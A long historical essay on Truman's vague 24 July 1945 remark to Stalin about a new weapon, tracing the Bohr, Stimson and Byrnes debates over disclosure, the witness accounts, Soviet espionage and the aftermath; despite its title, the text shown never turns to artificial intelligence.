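# Truman's hint to Stalin at Potsdam about the atomic bomb, and its use as a precedent for informing rivals about advanced AI

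## The argument over telling the Soviet Union, 1943 to July 1945

On 24 July 1945, at the Allied conference in Potsdam, outside Berlin, President Harry Truman told Soviet leader Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusually destructive force. Truman did not say it was an atomic bomb or propose talks about it.

American and British officials had argued since late 1943 about whether to tell the Soviet Union anything about the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, an American-led programme with British participation, built the first atomic bombs. Anglo-American documents often called the work Tube Alloys, its British code name. The Soviet Union was fighting Germany alongside both countries, but neither government had told it about the project, which it had learned of from its spies. Disclosure here means one government deliberately telling another about a capability. It can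 range from the bare fact that the capability exists to technical detail, and the people arguing about disclosure often had different amounts of information in mind.

The United States shared little of its atomic work with Britain in 1942, and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, pressed for more. According to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he warned that Germany or Russia might otherwise win the race for a weapon they could use for blackmail. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt restored full exchange. They also promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without mutual consent. The promise about information gave Churchill a veto over any American decision to tell Stalin about the bomb, and he wanted the partnership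 partly as a guard against the Soviet Union.

### Bohr's case for an early approach

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the project when he reached England. He then went to the United States to help at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. According to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, Bohr had also come to argue for an early approach to the Soviet Union, with the agreement of Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of the uranium work. Oppenheimer gave this account in lectures that The New York Review of Books later published in shortened form.

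Bohr put the argument to Roosevelt in a memorandum of 3 July 1944 and a supplement of 24 March 1945. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) prints long passages from both. Bohr thought the American and British lead would be short, because the project, though huge, had proved far smaller than anyone might have expected, and the work kept turning up easier ways to make the explosive material. By March 1945 he believed that any nation with great industrial resources might soon be able to follow. He also inferred that Soviet scientists were looking at practical nuclear problems, after the Soviet embassy in London gave him a letter in April 1944 in which the physicist Peter Kapitza invited him to work in Russia. According to Oppenheimer, Kapitza wrote of hard times and of working again among colleagues.

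Bohr reasoned that if the lead was short, a race would follow, and "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". An ordinary treaty could not prevent the race, because a country could break it in secret. He wanted international control, which then meant placing atomic weapons and materials under binding agreements or an international body. Governments would have to open their science, their large industrial plants and their military preparations to one another. Bohr accepted that no government would do so without a guarantee of common security. In the 1945 supplement he added a technical argument that inspection could work. Producing the active materials took special efforts, however refined the method, so supervisors with a right of access would be able to detect it.

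Bohr's most distinctive argument was about timing. In mid-1944 the Allies still needed each other, and he expected serious disagreements between them once Germany fell. If the side that was ahead made an offer then, before it had a finished weapon, it would give up little and might remove a cause of distrust. Talks would also help the governments judge each other's sincerity, which he wrote they could do only by discussing what each would concede. In the supplement he warned that a later offer, especially one made after rival preparations were well advanced, might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

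Bohr asked for very little disclosure at the start. He wrote in 1945 that preliminary consultations need only ask what each partner's attitude would be if the known prospects of physics came true on a scale that called for exceptional action. A diplomat could ask that without revealing any technical facts. In Oppenheimer's somewhat fuller version, Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin about the coming problem and their common responsibility for it. This first conversation would not include weapon designs, and Bohr wrote that the initiative should not impede the project's immediate military purpose. The sweeping openness in his memoranda was part of the agreement he hoped to reach afterwards, which would bind every country alike.

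Bohr's case was weakest on the Soviet response. He wrote that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once the partners had thought about the consequences of refusing. In the memoranda, he gave little support for this beyond wartime goodwill, the old ties between scientists and the shared danger. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr knew an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union. Bohr hoped that the offer itself, with its promise of cooperation in science and industry, might change Soviet policy, but nobody could show in 1944 that it would.

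### Churchill, Roosevelt and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Early in 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt, described Bohr's ideas to the President, who was interested and sent an encouraging message back to London through Bohr. Churchill met Bohr that May, but the meeting went badly. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had not prepared the prime minister, and the two men bickered while Bohr hardly got to speak.

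On 22 May Bohr wrote to Churchill, worried that he had given the wrong impression (Bohr 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*). He assured Churchill that he had not meant to comment on how the statesmen had arranged the joint project. He then delivered the message he had carried from Washington, that the President saw in the bomb "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" and hoped to find a way of handling it together with Churchill. The letter mentions a future competition and the problem of control, but not the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

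Roosevelt had a long talk with Bohr in August 1944, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged. On 7 September, Bohr again urged an agreement on control in *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA* (Bohr, 1944). Oppenheimer suspected that a note Bohr sent after the meeting did harm, because Bohr suggested in it that scientists who had trusted one another before the war might help prepare for an agreement. Leaders worried about leaks could easily have taken that as an offer to talk to Soviet colleagues.

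Later that month Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short aide-mémoire (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). In it they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" as a step towards international control. They wanted the utmost secrecy to continue, and agreed that they might, "after mature consideration", use a bomb against Japan. They also agreed that their countries should keep collaborating after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes. They called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

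Oppenheimer thought that Roosevelt and Churchill had completely misunderstood Bohr. He was right as far as the wording goes, because Bohr had proposed a private conversation with one allied government and they rejected an announcement to the world. But a better explanation might not have changed the outcome, since they had just committed their two countries to a postwar partnership and wanted to keep the Russians out of it more than anyone else.

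Their suspicion of Bohr had little support among the Americans who ran the project. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) recorded on 23 September that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about its more secret parts. Bohr nevertheless had no further access to the President. Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to any of his advisers. After his death American officials had no authenticated text of it, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy, which Churchill sent him in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

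### The reasons for keeping quiet

Even someone who understood Bohr correctly could have had reasons not to tell Stalin. One was the obligation to Britain. British scientists had helped push the Americans into a full-scale programme, and Churchill had a written promise that neither country would inform a third without the other's consent. A president who told Stalin on his own would have broken that promise to his closest ally in the middle of a war, without knowing how Stalin would respond.

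Another reason not to tell the Soviets was leverage. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, argued that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of world peace would greatly increase. He believed that the Soviets needed twenty years to build a bomb. On that estimate, an early offer of control would give up two decades of advantage in exchange for a promise. Stimson also saw the bomb as a source of leverage. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes his diary for mid-May 1945, in which he compared the American position towards Moscow to a "royal straight flush" and called the bomb the "master card" of American diplomacy. A few days later Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin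 until July, when the first device would have been tested. The historian Gar Alperovitz reads this as evidence that Truman planned to use the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, while Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that the conference was timed to intimidate the Soviets. Either way, the bomb could provide leverage only if Stalin eventually learned about it, so the argument supported telling him later and on American terms rather than keeping it secret indefinitely.

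The deepest objection was distrust of the Soviet system, which Stimson stated best in *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, a paper he wrote at Potsdam on 19 July 1945. He held that suspicion was bound to exist in any society controlled from above by secret police. Even an understanding with Stalin might not last, because policy in such a state was "tied up with the life of one man" and a successor could reverse it. He concluded that no international body with such a state among its leading members could control atomic energy effectively. This challenged the central assumption of Bohr's plan, that openness would grow out of an agreement. Stimson had come to think that the Soviet Union might have to become more open before any agreement was safe.

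### From the Bush-Conant memorandum to the Interim Committee

Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime scientific research office, came to a view close to Bohr's. On 22 September 1944 Roosevelt talked to him for about an hour and a half, with Cherwell present, and touched on atomic relations with Britain after the war. Bush was alarmed that the President was settling such questions without advice. According to the Department of Energy, he suspected that Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb between the United States and Britain and use it to control the peace of the world. He told Stimson that this might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts to build their own bomb and end in a catastrophic conflict.

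On 30 September Bush and James Conant, the chairman of the National Defense Research Committee, sent Stimson a memorandum. They estimated that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years and warned that far more powerful hydrogen bombs might follow. To prevent an arms race, they proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors would have unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities in every country. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the plan to Roosevelt.

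Much of the dispute about leverage depended on this estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. The United States had time to wait for better terms if Groves was right, but perhaps only four years to find them if Bush and Conant were. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just under five years after the memorandum.

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Truman had to take up the question with almost no background. On 25 April Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on the bomb. Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) called it "practically certain" that the United States could not keep its sole position indefinitely. Groves brought his own paper, which praised a continued lead. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Groves's paper ran to 23 pages, that the meeting lasted no more than 45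 minutes, and that Truman complained that he did not like reading papers. Truman can hardly have weighed Stimson's position against Groves's that day.

In early May Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise the President on atomic policy. Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who represented Truman. A panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised the committee. On 31 May the committee discussed relations with Russia at length. Stimson wrote in his diary that day, as quoted by the online magazine Inkstick, that he had told the members the project might mean "the doom of civilization" or its perfection. *The Interim Committee* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recounts that Oppenheimer proposed a free exchange of information on peaceful uses of atomic energy. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of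 staff, was sympathetic and even suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test.

Byrnes opposed talking to the Russians. He wanted the United States to push ahead alone with research and production as fast as possible, and to use its atomic monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee largely followed him, tentatively deciding that the country should stay ahead in atomic weapons while seeking adequate political agreements with Moscow. This left open who would say what to Stalin.

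When Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June, the advice was still to tell the Soviet Union nothing before the bombing of Japan. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the two men agreed that Truman would stall if Stalin raised the subject at the coming conference. They also discussed later asking the Soviets for settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria in return for a share in the work. Stimson outlined a scheme of international control in which every country would publish its atomic work and an international committee would have full power to inspect. He admitted that the Soviets might refuse, and he insisted that the United States should disclose no secrets until control was in place.

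The physicists changed the committee's position within about two weeks. In June the panel recommended that, before using the weapon, the United States tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress on atomic bombs and might have them ready during the war. It also recommended inviting suggestions on how to cooperate so that the development improved international relations. On 21 June the Interim Committee adopted much of this. According to the Department of Energy, it advised Truman to tell Moscow that the United States was preparing an atomic bomb and intended to use it against Japan, and said he might propose later talks to ensure that the weapon became "an aid to peace".

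### What Stimson advised Truman to say

By early July Stimson had turned the recommendation into a rough script, which he described on 4 July to the Combined Policy Committee, the Anglo-American body created by the Quebec Agreement. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records his reasoning that the United States would probably use the bomb within a few weeks of the conference. If Truman said nothing about it to Stalin there, his silence might seriously damage frankness among the three Allies once the bomb was used.

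Stimson had therefore advised Truman to watch the atmosphere first. If the President found real frankness on other questions, he might tell Stalin that the United States was working on "the development of atomic fission for war purposes", that the work had gone well, and that it would soon try to use a weapon but could not be certain of success. He could add that, if the weapon succeeded, the Allies would need to discuss how to handle it in the interests of world peace. If Stalin pressed for more at once, Truman might answer that he was not prepared to take the matter further yet.

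Stimson's version was close to the opening conversation Bohr had wanted, since it named the subject, invited talks and gave away no designs. But it came a year later, and it would reach Stalin together with the news that the Americans were about to use the bomb. Bohr had warned in March that an offer made so late could look like coercion. Stimson's version also depended on Soviet good behaviour at the conference, while Bohr had seen the approach as a way to create trust.

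Stimson's doubts grew once he reached Germany and saw how the Soviets ran the territory they occupied. In his paper of 19 July he urged Truman to "go slowly in any disclosures" and to consider how the United States might use its head start to change the Soviet system. He left the paper with Truman on 21 July, explaining that he had not fully thought through the opinions in it. Truman handed it back the next morning and said that he had read it and agreed.

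Churchill dropped his objection at almost the same time. Stimson's diary for 22 July, quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, records that the prime minister had just read the report of the first successful test. He was no longer worried about telling the Russians and was rather inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. He, Stimson and the two others present all favoured telling the Russians at least that the work was under way and that the Allies meant to use the weapon if it succeeded. Stimson had by then given Truman two different answers in about three weeks on whether to go further and invite Stalin to talks.

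## What Truman told Stalin on 24 July 1945, and what Stalin already knew

Truman had decided to tell Stalin something several days before Stimson urged him to go slowly. The first test of an atomic bomb, code-named Trinity, succeeded in the New Mexico desert early on 16 July, and a short message brought the news to Truman in Germany. He had lunch alone with Churchill on 18 July. *Truman's Diary Entry, 18 Jul 1945* records that they discussed "Manhattan (it is a success)" and adds, "Decided to tell Stalin about it".

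Churchill described the same talk in a note for his War Cabinet, which the State Department reprints. Truman seemed determined to tell the Russians and thought the end of the conference would be the best time. Churchill suggested tying the news to the test instead. The test had only just happened, so Truman would have a good answer if Stalin asked why his allies had not told him before. Churchill did not resist disclosure of "the simple fact that we have this weapon", which satisfied the Quebec Agreement's requirement for British consent. Truman repeated that he would refuse to give any particulars. The two men had therefore set the limits of the message six days before Truman delivered it. But Stimson and Cherwell were still doubtful about telling the Russians when they talked on 19 July, according to the State Department's extract from Stimson's diary.

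The full report on the test, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Groves, 1945), arrived by courier on 21 July. Groves estimated the energy of the explosion at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more. The blast had ripped a 70-foot steel tower from its foundations half a mile away, and Groves wrote that he no longer thought the Pentagon a safe shelter from such a bomb. Stimson read the whole report aloud to Truman and Byrnes that afternoon and found the President "tremendously pepped up". Churchill noticed the change at that day's session but did not know the cause. When he read the report the next morning, he told Stimson that Truman had been "a changed man" who "generally bossed the whole meeting", as the State Department quotes him.

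On the morning of 24 July, Stimson brought Truman a telegram with the likely dates for bombing Japan. The *Stimson diary* (1945) records that Truman was "highly delighted" and said it gave him his cue for the public warning to Japan. Stimson also told Truman he had the impression that General Marshall no longer thought the Russians were needed in the Pacific war. Truman spoke to Stalin that evening.

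### The witnesses

The conversation took place at about 7:30 p.m. in the Cecilienhof Palace, just after the day's plenary meeting. Nobody has found an official record of it. Truman wrote at length about the bomb in his diary the next day but did not mention telling Stalin (Truman, 1945, *Personal diary, July 25, 1945*). Historians have to rely on what people wrote or said later, usually years later.

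The State Department presents four of these accounts together. In his 1955 memoirs, Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" to Stalin "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". According to Truman, Stalin showed no special interest and said only that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. In Byrnes's version, published in 1947, Truman told Stalin about a new bomb, far more destructive than any other, which the United States would use very soon unless Japan surrendered. Stalin said he was glad and hoped they would use it. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wrote in 1950 that the President had described a weapon "more potent than anything yet seen in war" and that Stalin had expressed hope that the Americans would use it effectively.

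These three accounts agree fairly well, but they all come from Truman. Byrnes heard about the conversation from him on the drive back to their quarters, and Leahy based his report of Stalin's reply on what Truman said later. Churchill, whose account appeared in 1953, was watching from about five yards away and did not claim to have heard anything. He thought Stalin looked delighted. While they waited for their cars, Churchill asked Truman how it had gone, and Truman answered, "He never asked a question." Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, was also watching, and in his 1965 memoirs he remembered only a nod and a brief thank-you from Stalin.

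Sources disagree about who was present. Charles Bohlen normally interpreted for Truman, and both Truman and Byrnes later placed him in the conversation. Bohlen told a State Department historian in 1960 that this was wrong. He said Truman had walked over alone to keep things casual, and Stalin's interpreter, Vladimir Pavlov, had translated. The State Department's *Truman–Stalin conversation, 7:30 p.m* lists only Truman, Stalin and Pavlov. Bohlen is the better witness here, since he was unlikely to forget whether he had interpreted, and he could explain why he had not. He recalled, in a passage quoted in the historian Michael Gordin's *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, that Truman had told him to stay behind so that nothing would look momentous. Some histories, such as the one on Atomic Archive, say Truman approached Stalin "without an interpreter". He had no American interpreter with him, but Pavlov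 was there to translate.

The Soviet accounts came later still. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, recalled in old age that Truman had taken "Stalin and me aside with a secretive look", but nobody else noticed him there, and Gordin thinks Molotov more likely heard about it from Stalin right afterwards. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet commander, published his memoirs in 1969. He was at Potsdam but did not take part in the conversation. Only three people certainly heard the words, and neither Stalin nor Pavlov left a transcript from the time.

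### What was said

Every account that addresses the point agrees that Truman did not call the weapon atomic. It is less clear whether he called it a "bomb". "Weapon" has the most support, since Truman, Leahy and Molotov all use it. Byrnes wrote "bomb" in 1947 but "new and powerful weapon" in his second set of memoirs, in 1958. Truman also wrote on the back of a conference photograph that he had told Stalin the Americans expected to drop "the most powerful explosive ever made" on the Japanese (*Truman's handwriting on the back of a Potsdam photograph*, Truman Library, 1945). If Truman did speak of dropping an explosive, Stalin would have known it was a bomb even if Truman didn't use the word.

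The often-repeated claim that Stalin hoped the Americans would use the weapon on Japan depends entirely on Truman, who did not always include it in his accounts. On the back of the photograph he wrote that Stalin "smiled and said he appreciated my telling him", which is close to what Eden remembered. Stalin may well have added something polite about the Japanese. Such a remark would be weak evidence of real approval, because he had his own plans for the war in Asia. He told Truman on 17 July that he would enter it on 15 August, but he declared war on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima. American Heritage's *His newly discovered diary reveals how the President saw the conference* takes the change of date as a strong sign that he feared the fighting would end without him.

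The table below compares Truman's remark with the message Bohr had proposed and the wording Stimson had discussed with the British on 4 July.

| | Bohr's proposal, 1944–45 | Stimson's wording, 4 July 1945 | Truman's remark, 24 July 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the weapon | Atomic physics named as the subject, without technical facts | "Atomic fission for war purposes" | A new weapon of unusual destructive force |
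| Readiness | A prospect that might come true | Good progress, but success uncertain | The United States has it |
| Intended use | Not part of the opening question | An attempt to use it shortly | Against Japan, according to Byrnes and Truman's note |
| Offer of later talks | Yes, and the main purpose | Yes, if the weapon worked | None in any account |
| Answer to questions | No designs at this stage | Not prepared to go further at present | Stalin asked none; Truman had resolved to give no particulars |

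Stimson had planned to warn that the weapon might fail, but the test had worked, so Truman could go further and speak of it as something the United States had. He did not say that it was atomic or offer talks. Omitting the offer was the larger departure from Bohr's plan, because it left Stalin with nothing to respond to.

### Why Truman said so little

Byrnes gave the most direct explanation to the historian Herbert Feis in 1958. He said he had concluded that bringing the Soviet Union into the Pacific war would be catastrophic for the United States and China. He therefore thought it better not to let Stalin know the bomb's full potential, because Stalin might hurry to join the war. He and Truman agreed on what to say, and Truman told Stalin in passing, in a conversation that Byrnes thought had lasted no more than a minute. The editors' notes to the National Security Archive's *Letter from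 the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945) give this account, which they take from a Russian history of the bomb.

Byrnes was speaking thirteen years later and mistakenly placed Bohlen in the conversation, but evidence from that week supports his account of the motive. In a journal entry for 24 July, quoted in a Stanford chronology, his assistant Walter Brown wrote that Byrnes was "hoping for time" and believed Japan would surrender after the atomic bomb, so that Russia would "not get in so much on the kill" and would have weaker claims against China. The day before, Churchill had remarked that the Americans plainly did not want the Russians in the war against Japan at present.

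It is less clear how far Truman shared this aim. On 17 July he had welcomed Stalin's promise to enter the war and expected it to finish Japan. The next day he wrote in his diary, in an entry quoted by Awesome Stories, that Japan would surrender before Russia entered the war and that he would tell Stalin about the bomb "at an opportune time". He did not connect the two thoughts in writing. He had also promised Churchill to withhold particulars, and he had just read and agreed with Stimson's paper advising caution. Either reason would have been enough to keep the message short.

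Other writers see the remark as a display of strength. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Potsdam* (2016) holds that Truman wanted Stalin to know in order to strengthen his bargaining position, and that wartime secrecy made him vague. The report of the test certainly made Truman bolder in the negotiations. But he took care to make the remark sound unimportant, so much so that Bohlen wondered whether Stalin had understood it. He would hardly have done that if he wanted to frighten Stalin into concessions. His approach makes more sense if he wanted to be able to say afterwards that he had told his ally, while revealing as little as he could before the bombing. Stimson had warned that complete silence would do damage, and Churchill had been considering how to answer Stalin's reproaches. A casual remark addressed both concerns, and it also suited Byrnes.

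### What Soviet intelligence had collected

The Americans planned to keep Stalin in the dark about the bomb's potential, but Soviet intelligence had been receiving information about the atomic programme since the autumn of 1941, according to *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb*, a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Nobody in the American delegation seems to have suspected this.

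The Soviet Union also had its own small project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) dates the official programme to 1939. The government gave it much lower priority after the German invasion in 1941, then revived it in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The physicist Igor Kurchatov was its scientific director. Ord considers the project's shortage of uranium a serious constraint. The Manhattan Project at its peak employed about one in every thousand Americans. Kurchatov's group could not copy an effort that large, but it could save time by learning which methods had worked.

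Much of the best material came from inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on details of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, supplied cruder information. The Soviet security services treated the subject as urgent well before Potsdam. On 2 October 1944, state security commissar Boris Merkulov assured Lavrenty Beria, the head of internal affairs, that his agency was still gathering more detailed information on uranium work abroad (Merkulov, 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)*).

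Merkulov's agency produced a much more precise report for Beria in July 1945. The letter, published in translation by the National Security Archive, is dated 10 July but was typed on the 6th. It gave 10 July as the expected date of the first American test explosion, six days too early. It described the structure of the bomb from the centre outwards: an initiator of beryllium and polonium, a 5-kilogram sphere of plutonium, 11 centimetres of aluminium and 46 centimetres of explosive, for a total weight of about 3 tons. It also listed American stocks of uranium-235 and plutonium. In his diary on 25 July, Truman put the explosive at thirteen pounds, or about 5.9 kilograms, which is close to the Soviet figure. The report's worst error was the strength of the explosion. Merkulov's sources expected the equivalent of 5,000 tons of TNT, a third or less of what Groves reported.

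Nobody has proved that Stalin saw this letter. The Russian editors think it quite possible that Beria told him about it before he left Moscow for Potsdam on 16 July. Their indirect evidence is that the original is missing from Beria's papers, though they add that nobody has searched Stalin's for it. The agency had been reporting on the American project for years, so the case that Stalin knew about the project does not depend on this letter. But without knowing whether he had learned of its contents, historians cannot say exactly what he expected when Truman walked over to him.

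On 7 August Molotov, with "something like a smirk", told Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, that the Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to. Harriman reasonably took this to mean that the bomb had been no secret, and he supposed, as Gordin quotes him, that only the success of the test had surprised Stalin. If so, Stalin, who already knew about the project, learned from Truman's vague sentence that the weapon worked.

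### Whether Stalin grasped what it meant

Truman never doubted that Stalin had failed to understand him. On the back of another photograph, the Truman Library's *Crowded Meeting Room at The Potsdam Conference* (1945), he wrote, "He didn't realize what I was talking about!" The library dates the two photographs to 17 and 19 July, before the conversation, so Truman must have written on them later, but nobody knows when. Both notes record what he concluded from Stalin's manner, and Stalin would have behaved in much the same way if he already knew about the bomb and wanted to hide that he knew.

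Zhukov, by contrast, wrote that Stalin did not show his feelings in front of Truman, but told Molotov that evening, "We need to discuss with Kurchatov the acceleration of our work". Zhukov thought Truman's purpose was "political blackmail". Molotov likewise said "we got the point at once" and that Truman had wanted to shock them. Valentin Berezhkov, who had interpreted for Stalin at earlier wartime conferences, also said in an interview that Stalin understood immediately. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary, Berezhkov believed Stalin saw an attempt at blackmail connected with Poland's borders.

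These three men had reasons to remember Stalin as unsurprised by what Truman said. They gave their accounts after the Soviet Union had become a nuclear power, and none of them had been the interpreter. Still, Stalin had received intelligence reports for years and very probably recognised which weapon Truman meant. Gordin goes further and concludes from Zhukov's story that Truman appears to have accelerated the Soviet programme. That conclusion relies heavily on one remark that Zhukov published twenty-four years later.

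Even if Stalin knew which weapon Truman meant, he may not have understood how much it would matter. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin did not take the bomb seriously until Hiroshima showed what it could do. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* similarly describes Stalin and Molotov as giving atomic bombs relatively little importance in a full-scale war, even while their agents worked hard to get the secrets. The size of the Soviet project supports this view. Stalin had good information for years, but before August 1945 he gave Kurchatov far fewer resources than a bomb required. He was fighting for survival for much of that time and may have distrusted reports that could have been planted, so the small project does not prove that he thought the bomb unimportant. Truman's remark may have made him want to move faster, but he ordered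 a crash programme only after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima.

### What the Americans knew about the spying

The Americans had known for some time that the Soviets were trying to learn about the project. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) shows that Roosevelt wanted security directed at Russia as well as Germany from the beginning, and knew the Soviets were gathering information. At the end of 1944 Stimson wrote in his diary that he had told Roosevelt the Russians were spying on the work but had "not yet gotten any real knowledge of it". He was right about the spying, but his belief that they had learned little was already out of date or soon would be, because Fuchs and Hall were both at Los Alamos.

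Truman and Byrnes carried this false comfort to Potsdam, where they assumed that Stalin knew nothing about the bomb. In 1958 Byrnes acknowledged that others attributed Stalin's indifference to what his spies had told him, but he still believed that Stalin had not grasped the importance of the news. Fuchs confessed to the British in 1950 and his case was front-page news around the world, yet in 1959 Truman told an interviewer that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon".

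## What followed, and how historians judge the hint

At Potsdam, Truman did not tell Stalin that the new weapon was atomic. He publicly announced that it was thirteen days later, on 6 August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, his government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for the US Congress, describes the report as an explanation of the basic science, kept within the limits of security, that was meant to help the public understand the bomb. The Smyth Report gave the public far more information than Truman had given Stalin nineteen days earlier, and much more than Bohr or Stimson had wanted to tell him in a first conversation.

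### The Soviet decision of August 1945

Hiroshima affected Stalin in a way that neither his spies' reports nor Truman's hint had. According to Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan*, a popular history, the scale of the destruction shocked the Soviet leaders. Stalin's daughter, Svetlana Alliluyeva, who was at his country house at the time, recalled that the bombing preoccupied everyone there and that her father paid her little attention.

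On 20 August Stalin made the bomb a top priority. The State Defense Committee's *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (1945) put Beria in charge of a new committee. It had practically unlimited authority and answered directly to Stalin, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute that publishes translated Soviet documents. In point 13 of the decree, Stalin told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work to get fuller technical and economic information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs. The Americans had published the Smyth Report eight days earlier, but Stalin plainly wanted more information than it contained.

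The decree greatly enlarged an existing project. The Wilson Center Digital Archive treats a decree of September 1942 as the official start of the Soviet bomb project, although Ord dates an atomic programme to 1939. In May 1945, two months before Potsdam, another decree ordered more uranium mining and ore processing. Stalin created the Special Committee almost four weeks after Truman's remark but only two weeks after Hiroshima, which fits Holloway's view that the bombing convinced him, rather than anything he had heard earlier.

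### Stimson's change of mind

In July Stimson had advised Truman to go slowly with the Soviets until their society became more open. He withdrew that advice on 11 September. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) wrote that the United States could not use the bomb as a lever to change the Soviet system, because the Soviets would resent such a demand so much that an agreement would become less likely. He still wanted the system to change but now thought cooperation on the bomb might speed this up, which was close to what Bohr had hoped.

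Stimson compared two risks. If the United States approached Moscow at once, it would gamble on Soviet good faith, and the Soviets might produce bombs a little sooner. If it kept negotiating about other things with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and a secret arms race would follow. He thought the second risk was greater. He cared less about whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether they would be willing partners once they had it.

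Stimson's new proposal went much further than the script he had drafted for Potsdam. After talking to the British, Truman would propose to Stalin that all three countries stop making and improving bombs. The United States would impound its existing bombs if all three agreed never to use one in war without the others' consent. He insisted that the offer come directly from the United States. He thought the Soviets would not take a conference of many small nations seriously, and that they would respond less sincerely after a series of implied threats.

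The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September. According to the notes, Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson argued that the country had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Six officials agreed with him, among them Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson asked whether the United States should "give everything and receive nothing", and two other cabinet members sided with him. Three more wanted to wait or study the question further. Truman pointed out that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge only, not industrial knowledge.

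The press missed this distinction. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* repeated a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace had proposed revealing the secret of the bomb to Russia. Churchill and Roosevelt had misread Bohr in much the same way a year earlier. Stimson's supporters made the distinction carefully. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* noted that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make atomic weapons. Acheson called secrecy futile and dangerous, but he also advised against substantial disclosures beyond what was already public, according to a summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

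Byrnes opposed the approach. According to minutes published by the State Department, he told colleagues in October that he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation, and that he felt closest to General Groves's views. Truman never made the direct, private offer, so nobody found out how Stalin would have answered it. In November the United States, Britain and Canada agreed among themselves to pursue control through the United Nations, the kind of large forum Stimson had warned against.

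### From the London conference to the Soviet test

While Stimson was asking for an approach to Moscow, Byrnes was preparing to use the bomb as silent pressure on it. Bernstein quotes Stimson's diary for 4 September, which says Byrnes looked forward to having the bomb "in his pocket, so to speak" at the foreign ministers' conference in London. The conference failed, and Molotov responded to the pressure there with jokes. When he asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, Byrnes answered that Southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that he would use it if Molotov did not stop stalling.

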